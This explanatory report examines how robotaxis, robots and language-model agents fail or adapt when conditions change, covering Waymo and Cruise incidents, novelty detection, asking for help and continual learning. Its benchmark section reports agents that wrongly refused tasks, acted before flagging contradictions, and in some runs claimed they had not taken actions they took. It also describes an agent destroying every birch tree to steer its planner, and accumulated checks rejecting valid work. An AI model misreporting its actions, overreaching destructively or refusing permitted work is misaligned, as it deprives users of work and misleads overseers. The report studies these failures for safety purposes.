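Human drivers learn separately and have different habits, so they tend to make different mistakes. But Waymo's cars run copies of a few versions of the same software, so a fleet varies even less than the image classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues trained separately.

This affects how incidents cluster. Imagine that seven drivers approach a confusing closure, and each has a 1% chance of driving into it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all seven drive in is

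$$0.01^7 = 10^{-14}$$

If seven cars that always respond identically replaced them, there would be a 99% chance that none drives in and a 1% chance that all seven do. The expected number of entries is 0.07 in both cases, but the seven cars would always make the error together.

Real cars don't all respond in exactly the same way, because they see a closure from different angles and in different traffic. Human errors aren't fully independent either, as the vehicles that passed the Austin bus suggest. Still, Waymo's incidents came in groups: five on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November. The recall reports don't show whether all the cars in a group encountered the same closure.

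Shared software also means that a new fault can reach thousands of cars at once. The August 2025 release went out widely in mid-September, and Waymo dates the first known school-bus incident to 22 September. The engineers had changed the general method for predicting what other road users would do, and this affected a rule about giving way to buses. Waymo's tests before the release evidently didn't catch the fault. But the fix reached every affected car within two weeks, faster than anyone could correct a bad habit in three thousand human drivers.

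In March 2023, a car run by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, hit the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. Cruise told NHTSA that its software had wrongly predicted how the bus would move. Prediction also failed in the fatal Uber crash in Tempe. Cruise recalled 300 vehicles after this one collision because its other cars could have made the same error.

### How a fleet can be safer on average

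Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* quotes the company's earlier figures of 91% fewer serious-injury crashes, 80% fewer crashes causing any injury and 92% fewer crashes involving pedestrians.

To calculate such a figure, the company divides the number of driverless crashes of a given severity by the miles driven. It then compares this rate, $r_W$, with an estimated rate for human drivers in the same areas, $r_H$:

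$$\text{reduction} = 1 - \frac{r_W}{r_H}$$

If human drivers would have had 100 serious crashes over the same distance and Waymo's cars had five, the reduction is 95%. Chance has some effect on so small a number, so the expected number of crashes for Waymo's cars could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6 to 11.7, a reduction of 88% to 98%.

The human crash rate is harder to establish than Waymo's because people don't report many minor crashes to the police. Researchers have to estimate how many are missing. Underreporting matters less for serious injuries, which are harder to overlook. The comparison also has to cover the same mix of roads for both, because freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. And the human average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so being safer than average is a lower standard than being as safe as a careful, sober driver.

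Insurance data also suggest that driverless cars are safer than human drivers. In 2024, the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with those for human drivers. The driverless cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Claims are a useful check because they don't depend on police reports, but Waymo employees were among the researchers, so the study wasn't independent. It also predates the company's public freeway service. The safety advantage on ordinary city streets is probably real and large, though its exact size is less certain.

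This record is compatible with the recalls because most crashes happen in ordinary traffic, where driverless cars can avoid many of the crashes that drunk, tired or distracted drivers cause. Closed lanes and stopped school buses make up a small share of driving, so even a high error rate there has little effect on the average. Training that minimizes average loss neglects rare events for the same reason.

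Crash rates also leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't end in a crash. Waymo reported no collisions in the school-bus incidents behind its 2025 recall or in the closed-lane incidents of autumn 2026, so those incidents don't count towards its crash rate. The company points out that its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. That ability may help explain why nobody was hurt, but it can't remove the danger entirely, because a child can step out from behind a bus too late for any car to stop.

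The overall crash rate can also fall while the risk to some people rises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers would cause 100 serious crashes over some distance, including one that injures a road worker in a closed lane. A driverless fleet covers the same distance and causes five, including three that injure road workers. The fleet causes 95% fewer serious crashes, but three times as many that injure road workers. Nobody has published the real rates per closure, and without them, Waymo's overall crash rate can't show whether its cars are safe enough around roadworks, which California's regulator had to decide.

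## How can an agent recognise an unfamiliar situation, and what should it do then?

An agent that can't handle a situation may still avoid harm if it recognises the problem in time and has a safe fallback, such as stopping or asking a person. Recognition is difficult because unfamiliar situations are rare and often look ordinary. Fallbacks can also fail. In San Francisco, Waymo's cars blocked streets while waiting for help, and a Cruise car worsened a woman's injuries by moving without waiting.

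### How detectors work and what they miss

One method scores how unlike the training data an input is. A neural network turns each camera image $x$ into a list of numbers $\phi(x)$, called features, so that similar scenes get similar numbers. The detector measures the distance to the nearest training example $x_i$ and raises an alarm if it is too large:

$$s(x) = \min_i \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x_i) \rVert$$

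A flooded corridor probably lies far from anything in the hospital robot's training data. But the score measures how unusual a scene looks, not how dangerous it is. A repainted wall may set off an alarm, while a change in lift policy won't, because the lobby looks the same as before.

Unusual combinations of ordinary things are especially hard for this method to detect. If the features mostly record which objects are present, the corridor with a parked bed, a wet-floor sign and an open fire door resembles many training scenes and gets a low score.

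A detector that is sensitive to rare combinations of objects would also flag many harmless scenes. Suppose beds appear in 10% of scenes, and wet-floor signs and open fire doors in 5% each. If they occur independently, all three appear together in 1 scene in 4,000. A busy corridor contains many combinations that are just as rare, and nearly all of them are harmless. This scene is dangerous because of how the three objects are arranged, which a measure of rarity doesn't capture.

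Another method trains several copies of a policy with different random seeds and raises an alarm when they choose different actions. The image classifiers trained by D'Amour and colleagues had similar accuracy on ordinary images, but their accuracy varied much more on pixelated ones, so disagreement can reveal inputs for which the training data didn't determine the answer. It may also reveal a strange combination if the copies have learned different ways of dealing with its parts. But copies trained on the same data can share a mistake. Every copy of the hospital robot has learned to take the main lift, so they will all still choose it the day after the hospital's policy changes.

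An agent can also predict what it will observe next and compare the prediction with what happens. This can reveal a changed rule that no camera image shows, such as when the robot calls the main lift and it doesn't come. But the robot can only detect the error after acting, so it may discover that a floor is slippery by sliding into somebody. Prediction errors can also be irrelevant to what the agent should do, as with the CartPole agent whose pushes were still right after gravity changed.

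Newer detectors for robots are designed to predict failure rather than novelty. *SAFECAST* (2026) builds on a method that looks for signs of failure in a policy's internal activity. In principle, such a detector can ignore a repainted wall that doesn't affect the task. But its developers need examples of failure, which are scarce for rare events.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that 1 situation in 10,000 is novel, and that a detector catches 95% of novel situations but also flags 1% of ordinary ones. A million situations include 100 novel ones, so the detector raises 95 true alarms. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which makes 9,999 false alarms. The chance that any given alarm is real is therefore

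$$\frac{95}{95 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.94\%$$

A perfect detection rate would add only five true alarms, but reducing false alarms would help far more. For half of all alarms to be real, the detector could flag no more than about 1 in 10,500 ordinary situations.

Requiring two detectors to agree could greatly reduce false alarms. If each had the rates above and their errors were independent, the pair would raise about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones. But their errors are rarely independent, because the same odd lighting or unusual trolley tends to confuse both.

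How an agent should respond to an alarm depends on the drawbacks of acting on it and of ignoring it. With about 1 alarm in 106 being real, asking a person every time is worthwhile only if ignoring a real alarm is more than 106 times as bad as asking. A hospital robot can slow down on weak evidence because it loses only a few seconds. Braking hard in traffic is riskier, so Uber programmed the one-second delay, which left its car in Tempe even less time to brake. People also get used to false alarms, and somebody who has approved a hundred harmless requests in a row may not look closely at the next one.

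### Asking for help with a statistical guarantee

A robot that can ask for help needs a rule for when it is unsure enough to ask. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) derived one in *Robots That Ask For Help* from conformal prediction, a statistical method that produces a set of answers containing the right one with a chosen probability. Their system, KnowNo, uses a language model to plan a robot's next step.

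In their example, somebody tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. With a target of 90% success and some invented confidence scores, the method works like this:

1. Before the robot goes into use, its developers collect 400 scenarios and mark the right action in each.
2. For each scenario, they calculate $\kappa$, which is 1 minus the model's confidence in the right action. A high $\kappa$ means the model gave the right action little credit.
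3. They sort the 400 values and take the 361st smallest as the threshold $\hat{q}$. Suppose it is 0.8.
4. In the kitchen, the model proposes four possible steps, adds "an option not listed here", and gives each a confidence. The robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least $1 - \hat{q} = 0.2$.
5. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

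If the model assigns 0.55 to the plastic bowl and 0.35 to the metal bowl, both options remain and the robot asks. If it assigns 0.9 to the plastic bowl, the robot goes ahead.

The guarantee comes from an argument about ranks. If the new scenario comes from the same source as the 400, its $\kappa$ is equally likely to fall in any of 401 positions in the sorted list. The robot keeps the right action if this $\kappa$ is no higher than the 361st value, which has a probability of 361/401, or just over 90%. This holds even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated, though the robot will then ask for help more often. For plans with several steps, Ren and colleagues apply the same argument to whole plans, scoring each by its least confident step. In their experiments, KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less human help than the methods they compared it with.

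The 90% is an average over scenarios, so a robot could meet the target and still fail in every evacuation. The guarantee also assumes that the person answers correctly, but a remote worker in Austin wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals.

The more serious problem is that the guarantee assumes new scenarios come from the same distribution as the calibration scenarios. It therefore no longer applies after a distribution shift, when the robot most needs help. After the hospital changes its lift policy, for example, the robot should take the service lift, but the model may still give the main lift a confidence of 0.97. Only the main lift passes the threshold, so the robot takes it without asking.

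More recent methods for robots still depend on this assumption:

- *INSIGHT* (2025) trains a model to predict when a robot needs help and compares it with conformal prediction. It notes that the conformal guarantees formally hold when the training, calibration and test data share a distribution, and it also tests the methods with moved and unseen objects, where they don't.
- *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) uses conformal prediction to limit how often a robot switches to a reworded instruction that doesn't help. Its proof relies on the same assumption.
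- *SAFECAST* notes that developers generally calibrate failure detectors under the original conditions, and tries to make them more robust with deliberately altered scenes. This widens the range of conditions that calibration covers, but somebody still has to choose the alterations.

### Do language-model agents ask or stop when they should?

*Don't Start What You Can't Finish* (2026) distinguishes three responses for an agent that can't proceed: clarifying what the user wants, requesting missing support or permission, and declining a task that can't be done in the current environment. The hospital robot might ask which ward a meal is for, ask for a badge that opens the lift, or report that the ward has closed.

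Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, tested whether 17 language models can tell when to refuse a task or ask about it instead of doing it. They built 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The agent should do the task in one version of each pair, but the other version changes one detail so that it should refuse or ask, for example by making two records contradict each other. An agent passes only if it gets both versions right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The table shows three of the results.

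| Model | Acted when it should | Held back when it should | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 had the best overall scores, but Gemini more often went ahead when it should have stopped, and Claude more often failed tasks it should have done. Across all 17 models, agents acted correctly in 80.6% of cases and held back correctly in 59.1%.

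In some tasks, the reason to stop emerged only while the agent was working. In 74% of the failures in these tasks, the agent carried on after the reason had appeared in a tool's reply, which fits the evidence from command-line tasks that recognising a change is not enough. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs where agents should have held back, they took the action and then claimed they hadn't. Agents were also no more careful with tasks that would change something than with tasks that only asked for information.

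Liu and colleagues ran each task once per model, and stronger models have come out since. But *PersonaCUABench* (October 2026) suggests that newer agents still seldom ask good questions. Its simulated users give agents computer tasks without saying everything they want. On information tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked for clarification in 23.0% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and no other model in more than 5%.

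The models asked 609 questions in total. Only 24% were about something the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already said. Asking didn't reliably improve results, partly because the simulated users sometimes gave answers that conflicted with the task.

Chat assistants have improved at asking clarifying questions. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), assistants averaged 24.2% on this measure, but the newest models at the time scored between 62% and 81%. The tests are too different to compare directly, but an agent in the middle of a task may well be less likely to ask than a chat assistant.

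Training can improve an agent's judgement about when to ask for missing information. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) gives agents programming and database tasks that each lack three to five pieces of information. Agents discover these gaps only as they work. Training rewarded them for asking about the gaps and penalised unnecessary questions. The trained agents found more of the gaps, asked more relevant questions and completed more tasks.

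### When every car asks at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The cars could therefore generally recognise the situation, but they sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to proceed and waited for an answer.

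Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above the usual number, answers slowed, and some cars waited at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

The cars logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of them, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the total overstates how often cars were stuck waiting for confirmation.

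A small calculation shows how a help desk that works well on normal days can fail so badly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute, and that each of 800 cars asks for help once every 40 minutes of driving. That makes 20 requests a minute, and hardly any car has to wait. Now a blackout makes each car ask once every 10 minutes. If $W$ cars are waiting, the other $800 - W$ send new requests, and the queue stops growing when

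$$\frac{800 - W}{10} = 40$$

This gives $W = 400$. Half the fleet is then standing still, and each car waits about 10 minutes for an answer. A staffing plan based on average demand doesn't allow for an event that makes all the cars need help at the same time.

The delays affected emergency services, according to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). A disabled Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. At a city hearing, Waymo said the surge in requests had also delayed answers on the hotline, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. The hotline, which was the backup for stuck cars, therefore failed at the same time as the main system.

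Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems mostly right, since the cars did what their designers intended. But the design contributed too, because a car that got no answer kept waiting. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so remote workers who deal with each car separately may not be able to clear a jam.

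Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send requests less often. These changes should help in the next power cut but may not help in other emergencies. The December outage also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and a car without a connection can't send requests. In July 2026, San Francisco's mayor requested state standards for driverless cars at major events and in emergencies, after Waymo cars were involved in gridlock on the Fourth of July (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026).

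### When pulling over causes the harm

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath. The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the crash in an analysis that Cruise (2024) filed with the state's regulator.

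| Seconds after the Cruise car hit her | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and its software records a side collision |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again to pull over |
| 3.8 | A front wheel spins because her body resists the car's movement |
| 5.8 | The software detects that one wheel has turned differently from the others, and begins to stop the car |
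| 8.8 | The car stops after dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph |

Exponent thought that a human driver probably couldn't have avoided hitting her. The car could have avoided her if it had braked as soon as she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact. It then dragged her because it carried out its fallback.

Cruise's software was supposed to make the car stop and stay where it was after a severe collision, and pull over to the outermost lane after a milder one to avoid blocking traffic. Just before the impact, the car's laser scanners detected only the woman's raised leg, so the software had no accurate position for her. It placed her at the side of the car instead of in front, so it treated the collision as a milder one and chose to pull over.

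The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of that lane in the wrong place. The software therefore calculated that the car hadn't yet reached an acceptable place to stop, so the car moved.

Unlike in the Tempe crash, a better object classifier wouldn't have changed this decision, because after a collision the software treated anything that wasn't a large vehicle as a person. The car eventually detected a problem by comparing the movement of its wheels. This probably prevented worse injuries, since the pull-over could have continued for up to 100 feet. Like other methods that rely on a mismatch between expectation and observation, this check worked only after the car had acted.

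Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) argues that a car should wait briefly for remote help after a collision, and shouldn't move until it has located every nearby person, including anyone underneath it. He suggests that Cruise may have designed its cars to move quickly because the public had criticised them for getting stranded and blocking traffic. The industry's term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash is "minimal risk condition", but Koopman points out that the risk isn't necessarily as low as possible.

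Cruise recalled 950 copies of the software. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) says that with the updated version, the car would have stayed where it was.

No single fallback is safe everywhere, as the two cases show. The Cruise car should have waited for a person, whereas Waymo's cars caused trouble by waiting too long. Delaying traffic for a few minutes matters little when somebody may be under the car, but it is serious when an ambulance is behind it. An agent therefore has to understand something about an unfamiliar situation to choose a safe fallback.

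### Keeping the agent out of conditions it can't handle

Developers can avoid some of these decisions by narrowing the operational design domain, as Waymo did when it halted freeway driving. This works best when the excluded conditions are easy to define and avoid. A freeway's location is fixed, so a car can plan a route around it, but a storm can arrive while cars are carrying passengers.

On 18 November 2026, Waymo suspended its service across San Francisco, the Peninsula and the South Bay as a storm flooded streets, according to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026). Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that the San Francisco pause came after several cars got stuck and caused traffic jams.

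Suspending a service also doesn't remove the cars already on the road. During the December blackout, the city received the most reports of problem cars between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped offering rides. A company therefore has to act early enough for its cars to get off the road while they can still drive safely.

### What to test a fallback for

Developers need to test a fallback in the conditions that trigger it, because those conditions may also stop it from working. A self-driving car can pull over safely in every test on a clear road and still do so dangerously after a collision, when something is blocking its sensors and someone may be underneath it. Tests should therefore include blocked sensors, wrong maps and cases where the car misjudges what happened.

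Ordinary driving won't provide enough of these tests. Cruise's fleet had driven more than five million miles before the crash without injuring a pedestrian, so the company had never seen how its cars would behave after injuring one. Simulations and staged crashes with dummies are the only practical way to get enough evidence.

A fallback that relies on people needs testing across the whole organisation, including cases where every car requests help at once, the network fails, or a remote worker gives the wrong answer. SFMTA wants regulators to require emergency plans that companies test with city agencies, in discussion exercises and on the road where needed, and update as their fleets grow. Koopman said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that after the blackout, regulators should demand proof that robotaxis would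 respond properly to an earthquake.

The hospital could run such a test during a fire drill. It would switch off the wireless network, sound the alarm while all the robots are out on deliveries, and check whether any stop in front of a fire door or block the way for beds.

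## How can a deployed agent be re-adapted?

A safe fallback can prevent an accident, but it doesn't deliver the medicines. If the change in the hospital is permanent, the robot needs to be re-adapted, which means restoring its performance under the new conditions. How long this takes depends on what has to change. A walking robot can adjust to a slippery floor in under a second, while retraining a neural network and testing the result may take months.

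### Adjusting within a second

A walking robot that steps onto oil has no time to collect data and retrain. Training one policy for every possible floor and load is also a poor solution, because the policy tends to become overcautious. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simulated two-legged robot trained on a very wide range of loads and floors learned to walk on its knees.

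Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, gave a four-legged robot a way to work out its current conditions and adjust its walk to them. Their method, rapid motor adaptation, does all the learning beforehand in simulation:

1. The simulator knows the friction, the load, the strength of each motor and other conditions, 17 numbers in all. An encoder compresses them into eight numbers, $z$. A network called the base policy learns by reinforcement learning to walk, given $z$, the robot's posture and its last action.
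2. A real robot can't look up those 17 numbers. Another network, the adaptation module, therefore learns to estimate $z$ from the last half-second of the robot's movements and commands. The simulator supplies the correct $z$ for each training example.
3. On the real robot, the adaptation module updates its estimate ten times a second, and the base policy chooses movements a hundred times a second. The weights of both networks stay fixed.

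If $x$ is the robot's state and $a$ its action, the adaptation module $\phi$ and the base policy $\pi$ compute

$$\hat{z}_t = \phi(x_{t-50:t-1},\, a_{t-50:t-1}) \qquad a_t = \pi(x_t,\, a_{t-1},\, \hat{z}_t)$$

This works because the same command has different results under different conditions. If a knee straightens less than it should, for example, the robot may be carrying a load. The estimate doesn't have to match the actual weight or friction, as long as it leads to the right movements.

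In simulation, the robot succeeded in 73.5% of runs with the adaptation module and 52.1% without it. A version that knew the true conditions succeeded in 76.2%, so half a second of movement contained nearly all the information the robot needed. With the module, the real 12 kg robot could carry another 12 kg, twice the heaviest load in its training, and it crossed oily plastic in 90% of runs. Without the module, it rarely fell under loads of more than 8 kg but didn't move forward.

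On the oil, the robot selected a way of walking it had learned in simulation rather than learning a new one, so the simulated conditions had to be broad enough for it to have learned a suitable walk. It also had no camera, and sudden drops on stairs sometimes made it fall.

Later work has improved the estimate and widened the range of changes agents can handle. *Track Any Motions under Any Disturbances* (2025) also trains the network to predict the robot's next states, so that it learns more about current conditions from past movements. *LocoFormer* (2025) uses a longer history, but its training takes a lot of compute and relies on a range of hand-designed tasks.

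In *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Li, Ai and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to changes in the robot's own body. Their robot dog estimates how far each joint can move and how much weight it is carrying, usually within about 0.4 seconds. The table shows its success rates in ten real-world trials per condition, with the change in place from the start.

| Change | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
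|---|---|---|
| One leg limited to 30% of its normal range | 20% | 80% |
| One leg limited to 10% of its normal range | 0% | 30% |
| Extra load of 2.5 kg | 30% | 70% |
| Extra load of 5 kg | 0% | 50% |

Adaptation clearly helped, and the robot learned to use its stiff leg as a crutch. But it still failed five of ten trials with a 5 kg load, even though its training had included loads of up to 7 kg. With so few trials, the true success rate in that condition could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

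### Repairing a model during a task

Half a second of movement can reveal a heavy load, but not that the main lift is now for beds only. To handle a changed rule, Goel and colleagues built an agent that keeps an explicit description of each action. The description lists the action's preconditions, which must be true beforehand, and its expected effects. For the hospital robot, calling the main lift might require standing next to the panel, and the expected effect would be that the doors open. The agent works like this:

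1. A planner combines actions into a plan that should reach the goal.
2. The agent checks each action's preconditions before carrying it out, and compares the result with the expected effects afterwards. It treats a mismatch, or a failure to find any plan, as a sign that something has changed. Separate neural networks look for unusual images and unusual behaviour by others.
3. The agent chooses a repair that fits the mismatch. If a precondition is false, it corrects its record of the scene and makes a new plan. If an action has unexpected effects, it rewrites the action's description. If it can't find a plan, it explores places it hasn't seen.
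4. If an action has no effect at all, the agent can repeat it, look for a missing precondition, or try related actions and objects. The hospital robot might call the lift again, look for a badge, and then try the service lift.
5. If nothing works, the agent uses reinforcement learning to search for another way to achieve the effect. It stores a successful solution for later use.

Goel and colleagues tested the agent on making a pogo stick in a world similar to Minecraft. A separate team introduced 288 changes, 72 of which the developers had never seen. The table shows how often four versions of the agent completed the task after a change.

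| Version | Changes known to the developers | Hidden changes |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, without neural networks | 67.7% | 57.1% |
| With reinforcement learning | 69.0% | 61.3% |
| With a network that monitors other actors | 67.0% | 57.2% |
| With both | 65.0% | 54.7% |

The agent therefore coped with many changes that nobody had prepared it for. Every version did 8 to 11 percentage points worse on the hidden changes, but this gap doesn't measure the effect of hiding the changes alone, because they all came from three categories, two of which were especially hard for the basic agent.

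The version with both additions was the best at detecting changes but completed the fewest tasks. Goel and colleagues think the additions interfered with each other. As the agent explored, it altered its surroundings, and other actors responded. The monitoring network then detected their responses as another change, which caused more exploration.

Reinforcement learning also produced some drastic solutions. After one change, new birch trees yielded no rubber, although the original oaks still did. The basic agent often chose a birch and gave up, but the learning agent destroyed every birch so that its planner could choose only oaks. A hospital robot that adapted this way might disable the main lift so that its planner could not choose it. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that exploration could remove every remaining way to reach the goal when actions are irreversible.

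Unlike most robots, their agent also received a ready-made description of each scene from the game. Its set of repairs was limited. To save time, the developers had it consider only one kind of missing precondition, holding a new object.

Holder and colleagues conclude in their review of the field that no existing method is enough by itself. For example, diagnosis and repair can fix a specific fault but don't produce a general model, and transfer learning helps an agent reuse old knowledge only after the agent has identified the change. They call for architectures that combine such methods, learn from very few examples, explain why a situation is new and share what they learn with other agents. They also note that people still adapted better than AI agents in tests with altered physics.

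Holder and colleagues expect language models to supply some of the missing knowledge and reasoning. The game-playing harness Schema already combines a language model with an explicit model that the agent can repair, though only in small, stable games.

### Why new learning can erase old skills

Goel and colleagues' agent can rewrite the description of one action without changing the others. A neural network usually can't do this, because the same weights support many skills. According to the history in *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), researchers showed in 1989 that training a network on one task after another can overwrite what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

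The cause is closely related to the neglect of rare events in ordinary training. If developers retrain the hospital robot only on trips in the service lift, every other situation has zero weight in its new average score. Training may therefore make the robot worse at passing beds without changing that score.

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, describe how much damage one update does. Suppose the weights are already as good as possible for the old tasks. A training step of size $\eta$ then moves them in the direction that reduces the loss on the new task fastest, which is the opposite of its gradient $g$. If the step is small, the loss on the old tasks rises by about

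$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g^{\top} H g$$

Here $H$ measures how sharply the old loss curves upwards in each direction. Suppose the curvature is 10 along one weight, which the robot needs for passing beds, and 0 along another that no old task uses. If $\eta = 0.1$ and $g$ has length 1, a step along the first weight raises the old loss by 0.05, while a step along the second doesn't change it. Ten equal steps along the first weight would raise the old loss by 5, a hundred times as much as one step.

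Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples into the new training data. They can also freeze the network and train a small set of extra weights, or add a penalty for changing weights that matter to old tasks:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}})^2$$

In this formula, $\theta_i$ is a weight and $F_i$ estimates its importance to earlier tasks. A larger $\lambda$ protects old skills better but makes it harder to learn new ones.

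A network can also lose its ability to learn, a problem known as loss of plasticity. Dohare and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, trained standard networks on long series of tasks. The networks gradually became worse at learning new tasks, until they did no better than a shallow network. One reason is that some units may come to output zero for every input. Training then has no signal for adjusting them, so they stay inactive.

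Dohare and colleagues preserved their networks' ability to learn by continually resetting a small share of the least-used units to random values. These networks were far smaller than today's language models, so the results don't establish how soon a large model would lose this ability.

### Learning around a fixed model

Language-model agents usually adapt without changing the model's weights. Instead, they update their memories, workflows and skills, as *PATH-Bench* (2026) describes. If $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $s$ for what the harness has stored and $e$ for new experience, an update changes only $s$:

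$$(\theta, s) \;\xrightarrow{\;e\;}\; (\theta, s')$$

An agent can adapt quickly by writing notes while its weights stay fixed, and a person can read or delete a note far more easily than a change spread across billions of weights. Preserved notes also helped agents greatly in ARC-AGI-3. But an agent with fixed weights can still forget, because it can overwrite useful notes and workflows.

Yu and colleagues showed this in simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. They began with a workflow for simple requests and had a language model rewrite it after failures on complex ones. The workflows accumulated checks. Each made sense as a response to some failure, but together they rejected valid actions and ended some tasks too early.

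They then told the model to preserve the main goals, output rules and precautions of the original workflow. With GPT-5.1 doing the rewriting, this raised success on simple requests from 41.8% to 52.8%, and on complex ones from 23.9% to 33.4%. Protecting old skills didn't weaken new ones here. Both versions had already been rewritten, so these figures show the benefit of the protection, not how much the agents had forgotten.

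In another test, the agent could store only a limited number of skills. When its maths problems changed from geometry to number theory, it gradually replaced useful geometry skills with new ones. Keeping everything can also hurt performance. The customer-service agents in Context2Agent Bench did worse as outdated rules piled up in their files. An agent needs to store when each rule applies as well as the rule itself.

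*Continual Learning Exam* tests whether agents improve with experience in office work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks with five levels each, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next. Later levels build on tools, preferences and facts from earlier ones. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels and finished all five in 23.3% of the tasks, even though it got feedback and a second attempt after a failure.

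The low score isn't clear evidence that the agent failed to learn. Failing the first level costs an agent all five, so the score also depends heavily on basic skill. Suppose an agent passes each level it reaches with a probability of 76% and never improves. The expected share of levels passed is

$$\frac{0.76 + 0.76^2 + 0.76^3 + 0.76^4 + 0.76^5}{5} \approx 47\%$$

It would finish about 25% of the tasks, so both figures are close to the best system's results. The real agent may still have learned something, because later levels may be harder. A better test of learning would compare the agent's performance on the same level with and without its earlier experience.

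### How adaptation can go wrong

An adaptive agent can respond to a change that hasn't happened. When Goel and colleagues ran 150 games with no changes, the agent with the network for monitoring other actors raised only three false alarms, but these affected two of the three series of games. A false alarm wastes a few seconds if it leads to a question, but may cause trouble for months if it leads to an update. If an agent has a 1% chance of making a wrong and permanent change each day, the chance that it makes at least one in a year is $1 - 0.99^{365}$, or about 97%.

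Temporary faults cause a similar problem. If the main lift breaks down for an hour, the robot should use another one without concluding that the hospital has changed its policy. One remedy is to give each new rule an expiry date and have the robot check it again.

Adapting an agent can make it perform worse than leaving it alone if the change in its environment is misjudged. Dai and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot on a slippery floor. The original policy handled 54% of the movement commands without failing. They then trained a new policy for the friction that a standard method had estimated from the robot's movements. The estimate was 0.89, but the true value was 0.25, and the new policy failed every command.

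An attacker could deliberately cause an agent to misdiagnose a change in its environment. Somebody who wants the hospital robots out of a corridor could block it every morning until the robots learn to avoid it. A robot with a fixed policy would return once the corridor was clear, but one that learns might stay away. If the robots share what they learn, as Holder and colleagues recommend, deceiving one could mislead the whole fleet.

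An update may also weaken safety behaviour that developers have already tested. Yu and colleagues measured only the forgetting of skills, but the same mechanism could affect safety rules. A robot that learns to deliver faster could become less careful around beds if neither the training nor the tests cover how it behaves there.

Frequent updates also make it harder to show that an agent is safe. If the hospital robot changes its policy every night, each version makes only 50 deliveries, far short of the 30,000 needed to show fewer than one serious failure in 10,000. Even if none of the 50 has a serious failure, that shows only that this version's failure rate is below about 1 in 17. Evidence from earlier versions is still somewhat useful if the changes are small, but a small change to the weights can have a large effect on behaviour in a rare situation.

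Rapid motor adaptation largely avoids this problem because its weights stay fixed. Developers can test in advance how the whole system responds to different loads and floors, which they can't do for notes that an agent hasn't written yet.

### Learning in use or retraining by developers

The best argument for letting agents learn in use is that they may need to adapt before a developer can retrain them. A robot that starts to slip has to adjust before it falls. Langley's underwater vehicle may have longer to adapt, but it could be out of contact when it meets unfamiliar conditions.

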